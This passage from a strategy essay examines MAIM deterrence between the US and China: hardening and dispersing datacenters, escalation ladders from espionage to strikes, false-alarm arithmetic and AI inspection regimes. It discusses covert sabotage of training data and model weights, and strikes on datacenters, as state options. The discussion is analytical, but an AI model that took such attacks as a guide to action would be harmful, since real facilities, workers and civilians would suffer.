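The numbers are invented and are too favourable to the defender, since the new chips would need buildings and power that the attack might also have destroyed. But *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* reaches a similar result with more detailed assumptions. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of present computing power barely changes its timeline. Attacking the few factories that make and package advanced chips produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker strikes early, because by the time AI is obviously dangerous, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

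The defender can also seize the surviving chips and give them to its leading company. In the model, handing over nine-tenths of them nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on datacenters and chip factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the leading company could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked. Overall, the essay estimates a delay of one to five years, and in no scenario is the delay longer than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. These estimates assume that the defender keeps building at full speed. Private investors might refuse to fund this, though a frightened government could pay instead.

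Recovery mattered much less for Wohlstetter's bombers, because a nuclear war might be over before anyone could build replacements. An AI race lasts for years, so chip factories and spare electrical equipment may help a defender more than thick walls. This weakens the analogy with the exposed bomber base. It also weakens MAIM, because a rival that cannot do lasting damage with one attack has to keep attacking.

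Dispersing training would make the attacker's job even harder. This is difficult to do with a large model because the chips must repeatedly combine their results, and long distances slow this down. Engineers can reduce the problem by having the sites exchange results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked large sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same training run. But protecting a run from a determined state would require spreading it over something like hundreds of small sites rather than a few enormous campuses.

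An intelligence recursion might be easier to disperse than a single training run. Much of the work would be running thousands of AI researchers and testing their ideas in smaller experiments, which need not all happen in one place. Dispersal could therefore make the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter one of the harder ones to bomb. Khoja accepts that less centralised training would erode MAIM, but suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power concentrated. Each state would be giving up a cheap way to protect its datacenters, so it would want good evidence that the others had done the same.

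### The danger during construction

A state that fortifies its datacenters remains exposed until it finishes, and its rivals know that their time to attack is running out. The payoffs from the earlier example show how this changes a laggard's decision. The laggard gets 5 if nobody races, 1 if the leader finishes its superintelligence, 2 after a successful maiming attack and 0 after a failed one. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success before the datacenter is fortified and a 20 per cent chance afterwards. Let *r* be the chance that the leader intends to race.

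If the datacenter will stay open, the laggard can wait and attack only if the leader races. That attack is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so waiting is worth 5(1 − *r*) + 1.6*r*. This is more than the 1.6 from attacking immediately unless the laggard is certain that the leader will race.

A fortress under construction removes that option. Once it is finished, an attack is worth only 0.4, so a laggard that has waited will put up with the leader's superintelligence and get 1. Waiting is now worth 5(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 5 − 4*r*, and attacking immediately is better if

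*r* > 0.85.

A government with ordinary doubts about its rival's plans would not meet that high bar. But Hendrycks and Khoja write that hardening datacenters in defiance of demands for transparency would amply confirm a state's belligerent intentions. If governments reason that way, starting to harden datacenters both raises *r* and sets a deadline.

Khoja proposes deterring the construction itself by threatening to maim any project that tries to build a large underground datacenter. Excavation on that scale takes years and is hard to hide, so this is one of the clearer lines a state could draw. But after Iran's attacks, every owner of a large datacenter has an ordinary reason to want thicker walls. A rival would find a half-built bunker as ambiguous as Soviet leaders found unsheltered American missiles, since it could protect a bank's records or a bid for superintelligence.

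States have sometimes let a rival finish a threatening project and sometimes attacked it first. The United States put about a thousand Minuteman missiles into hardened silos during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union did not attack during construction. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it began operating. The United States could already retaliate with other forces, while Iraq could not make a comparable threat. A nuclear power fortifying its datacenters could also retaliate, which should help deter an attack. But its rivals might have Israel's motive, because they would expect the finished project to threaten their survival.

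Hardening datacenters in small steps would probably be safer than building one heavily fortified site, because a rival would face no single completion date by which it had to decide whether to attack. The promise not to attack that Mazarr suggests might also help if both countries hardened at about the same pace. Neither measure would do much to reassure a country that was behind and believed superintelligence was close.

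An arrangement that leaves datacenters exposed may not last either. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* predicts that a state that has been attacked will move its leading projects into dispersed, hardened sites under military control. Repeated cyberattacks face the same difficulty, because the victim can repair each flaw after hackers exploit it. A maiming attack might delay the victim by a few years, but the next one would face a much better defended target.

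## Escalation ladders, warning and inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave AI projects exposed to attack, but they want states to start with small acts of interference and move to more severe ones only if a rival carries on with its project. Strategists call an ordered list of such acts an escalation ladder. Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND alongside Wohlstetter in the 1950s, published a nuclear version with 44 rungs in 1965. If both sides know the ladder, a state under attack can judge how serious its rival is and has several chances to stop its project. That would answer part of Wohlstetter's worry, since the gun duel was dangerous mainly because the first shot would settle it.

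### The rungs of the ladder

The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has five main rungs:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing and where it is weak;
2. covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, chip factories or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training);
3. overt cyberattacks, for example on a datacenter's cooling system or a nearby power plant;
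4. physical strikes on datacenters or the power plants that supply them;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A rival that catches a spy learns only that somebody is watching. Covert sabotage slows the rival's project and, if recognised, shows that the saboteur can reach it. A government that launches an overt cyberattack also shows that it is willing to take the blame, and one that launches a missile strike shows that it is willing to risk war. If it went on to wider hostilities, it would show that it cares more about stopping the project than about almost anything else in its relationship with the rival.

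In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sees another use for the ladder. An attacker may not know whether its milder methods work, so it has to try them before it can tell whether it needs harsher ones. Oscar Delaney's essay for IAPS adds to the list assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

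The same delay also helps the target, which can close security holes, move its chips and prepare to retaliate while the attacker works through the lower rungs. The B-47 bases were tempting targets because a surprise attack would catch the bombers on the ground, and a government that expects to need missiles in the end has a similar reason to skip the cyberattacks. Applying Wohlstetter's reasoning to the ladder is a reconstruction, but it suggests that states would find it easiest to climb slowly when they saw no urgency.

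### Whether covert sabotage can warn anyone

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to maim to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, which doesn't fit well with the first recommendation. The results of training a large model are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, and this would hide many attacks. A company whose new model turns out worse than expected because of an attack will probably look for a bug, in which case the attack has delayed the company without warning it.

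Once companies expect secret sabotage, they may also suspect it whenever a training run goes badly, and a government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that untraceable sabotage can still deter, since a company that expects to lose one in three training runs has less reason to start one, whoever is responsible. But an unexplained failure cannot serve as a step on an escalation ladder, because the victim can't tell which activity provoked the attack or what it would have to stop doing to avoid another.

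The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's enrichment program, but after security researchers exposed the worm in 2010, Iran kept enriching uranium and installed thousands more centrifuges.

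A saboteur could tell the victim privately what it had done and why. That would turn the sabotage into a warning, but it would also help the victim repair the damage and give it grounds to retaliate. Delaney mentions that China might take the easier course of merely claiming to have hidden malicious code in American models. The United States might then hesitate to use those models for military work, even if the claim was false. If a government made such claims repeatedly, its rivals would probably stop believing it.

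Open signals can also be misread. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The exercise did not concern AI projects, but officials had trouble reading ships and aircraft, which are far more familiar signals than corrupted training runs.

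### Knowing when to climb

An escalation ladder sets the order of a government's responses but not their timing. Uncertainty about timing was the main reason Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr feared a hair-trigger balance. As Mazarr recounts their argument, it will be very difficult to know when a rival's AI has reached the critical moment, so each side could easily misread the other. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the risk of miscalculation lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

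Defenders of MAIM propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, meaning a threshold that triggers a response once a rival crosses it. Abecassis raises several objections. Automation of research increases smoothly, so a company can keep adding a little more without ever doing anything that plainly justifies an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run with better tools and further training. A foreign government would have to follow all this from outside.

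Abecassis would prefer an earlier line that is easier to see, drawn around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had made a similar proposal in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. A line around chips would leave much less room for misunderstanding, but it would also delay many benefits of AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep.

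The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that intelligence agencies will rely too much on counting chips and datacenters, when a new algorithm may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model it had built for much less money than comparable American ones. Research spread over a dozen or more laboratories is also hard to follow, particularly in China, where leading companies work closely with the state. A government that is ahead also has a strong incentive to spread false information that makes it look behind.

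Arnold adds that espionage, the mildest rung, can raise tensions. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft.

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks the other side is close to superintelligence, and concludes that it must attack first. This closely resembles Schelling's burglar, but the reasoning holds only if attacking first prevents the rival's attack, and wrecking datacenters usually would not prevent it.

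### A false alarm

A warning that a rival has begun a recursion might be unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance the rival has begun one, and that an intelligence agency detects 80 per cent of real recursions but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. A warning would then be correct only about 30 per cent of the time.

In 1,000 such cases there would be 50 recursions, and the agency would detect 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms among the 950 harmless cases. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be right, even though the agency was fairly good at its job, because recursions are rare. If MAIM deterred most of them and the chance of a recursion fell to 1 per cent, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be right, so a government should trust any single alarm less as deterrence improves.

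Whether 30 per cent is enough to justify an attack depends on what the government thinks it would lose by waiting. With the payoffs used earlier (5 if nobody races, 1 if the rival finishes a superintelligence, 2 after a successful attack), waiting is worth 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is right. Attacking is better only if

*p* > 0.75,

so the government should wait. But suppose it expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it or rule it permanently, and puts that outcome at −10 instead of 1. Waiting is then worth 5 − 15*p*, and attacking is better if

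*p* > 0.2.

This government would attack on an alarm that is wrong 70 per cent of the time, and by its own standards that would not be a mistake. Its readiness to attack therefore comes from fear of the outcome as much as from poor intelligence. Mazarr expects no sudden leap, but accepts that leaders who did expect one might act on that belief.

RAND faced a similar problem with bombers that had to leave their bases on warning. Wohlstetter and his colleagues proposed a "fail-safe" procedure in which crews would fly towards their targets but turn back unless they received a definite order to continue. A false alarm would then waste fuel without starting a war. The lowest rungs of the MAIM ladder could serve the same purpose if a government answered an alarm with more spying or a demand for an explanation. Covert sabotage fits less well, because nobody can call it back. Its risks are low enough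 that a government might use it at 30 per cent confidence, and 95 of its 135 targets would then be harmless.

### Time and ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for these dangers too, and argue that clear escalation ladders and inspections would make misjudgements less likely than in an unregulated race. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would bring calm, but a weaker one to Mazarr, whose alternative also includes better intelligence and reassurance.

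They also think governments would have enough time to respond. They attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and reply that in most projections, going from a recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Arnold is less confident, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

Climbing the ladder takes a good deal of time. If a government needs six weeks to carry out each step and see whether the rival responds, five rungs take about seven months. It could climb all five during a year-long recursion if it noticed within the first five months, but a three-month recursion would leave time for only two. Delaney points out that speed also affects the motive. China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and may keep up and have no reason to attack if it is slow enough, so MAIM works best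 somewhere between the two.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can still deter. They point out that no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw an American nuclear response, and that courts enforce laws requiring people to behave "reasonably". If talks fail to make the limits clear, they expect the first mild attacks to show a rival that it has crossed one.

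The comparison with cyberattacks has a weakness, though. Nobody takes down a power grid by accident, so a cautious government can stay well short of whatever would provoke retaliation, but a company automating its research may drift towards a recursion without any single decision to begin one. Delaney's example of Russian jets and drones near NATO airspace is better. No one has specified exactly what would get them shot down. That uncertainty has not kept the jets away, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nobody would shoot.

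### How inspections would change the odds

A second source of information could turn the weak evidence from an alarm into strong evidence. Suppose inspectors visit after every alarm in the example, and they confirm 90 per cent of the real recursions and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the harmless projects. They would then confirm 36 of the 40 correct alarms and about 5 of the 95 false ones. About 88 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right, which is high enough to satisfy even the less frightened government above. Inspections would also clear about 90 companies that would otherwise have been under suspicion, and that gain is just as large.

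But inspectors who visit only after an alarm cannot find the ten recursions that the spies missed, and they would wrongly clear four more. Routine visits would do better. The calculation also depends on spies and inspectors making unrelated mistakes, but a state that can fool one may be able to fool the other.

A rival may also refuse inspection. Suppose states with something to hide refuse 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones, worried about trade secrets, refuse 30 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a recursion from 30 per cent to only about 56 per cent. Treating refusal as an admission of guilt would be a mistake unless inspections had become so routine that innocent states rarely objected.

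Hendrycks and colleagues compare inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military deployments. The treaty is an encouraging political precedent, but AI projects are harder to inspect. Aerial photographs can reveal a missile base, but not whether the chips in a building are being used to answer customers' questions or design a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI system could examine the code and commands inside a datacenter and report only whether the project was complying, since human inspectors might carry away secrets. However, both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and the host might suspect that it was a tool for spying or sabotage.

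Arnold objected in 2025 that such tools did not exist and might come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on them promising and add methods for verifying where AI chips are. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into adopting these tools.

Abecassis finds this circular because a state is supposed to use the threat of maiming to obtain inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. The example suggests a partial solution. A government with mediocre intelligence could start by requesting an inspection, since an alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time justifies a request even though it is a poor reason to attack. It is harder to say what the government should do if the other state refuses.

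How much inspection can achieve depends on what each state wants. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If so, inspections may be nearly enough, because each side would hold back once it was confident the other was doing the same. If Root's Prisoner's Dilemma is the better model, inspections would reveal cheating but not remove the reason to cheat, so a government would still need a way to punish it.

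### Whether the threatened state would back down

Suppose the signals are clear and the intelligence is good. The leading state may still carry on. Delaney breaks the question into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and gives a personal estimate for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent);
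- if so, China will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent);
- if it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The product of these estimates is about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are Delaney's own judgements and do not come from a model or a survey.

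The final figure, 25 per cent, is also a little odd. The second claim already includes a delay of six months, so the chance of such a delay should be 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then backs down. That leaves about 17 per cent for an effective attack after which the United States does not back down, and some of those cases could end in a major war. Delaney recognises that the United States might never race because it expects an attack, which is the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, but does not give this a separate probability.

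Delaney expects the United States to back down, mostly for political reasons. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China would probably accept limits on its own projects in return, and an American president could present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns. But giving way to an attack might look weak, and the United States might not believe a Chinese warning, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

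In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play out decisions of this kind by responding to an invented national security crisis in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response. Role-players do not have to live with the consequences, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do. But it fits the arithmetic above, in which the government most afraid of losing is the readiest to attack.

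Attitudes towards attacks on datacenters may be changing as well. One of Delaney's objections to MAIM is that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials grasp the stakes. In 2026 the American analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that the US government should in some circumstances consider military strikes on the datacenters supporting a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished it. Proposals like this make the threat of attack more believable, but they also give China a reason to protect its datacenters.

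The leading state might keep building despite sabotage, without backing down or going to war. Abecassis has seen this repeatedly in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. The American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, usually in secret, and both kept building, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.
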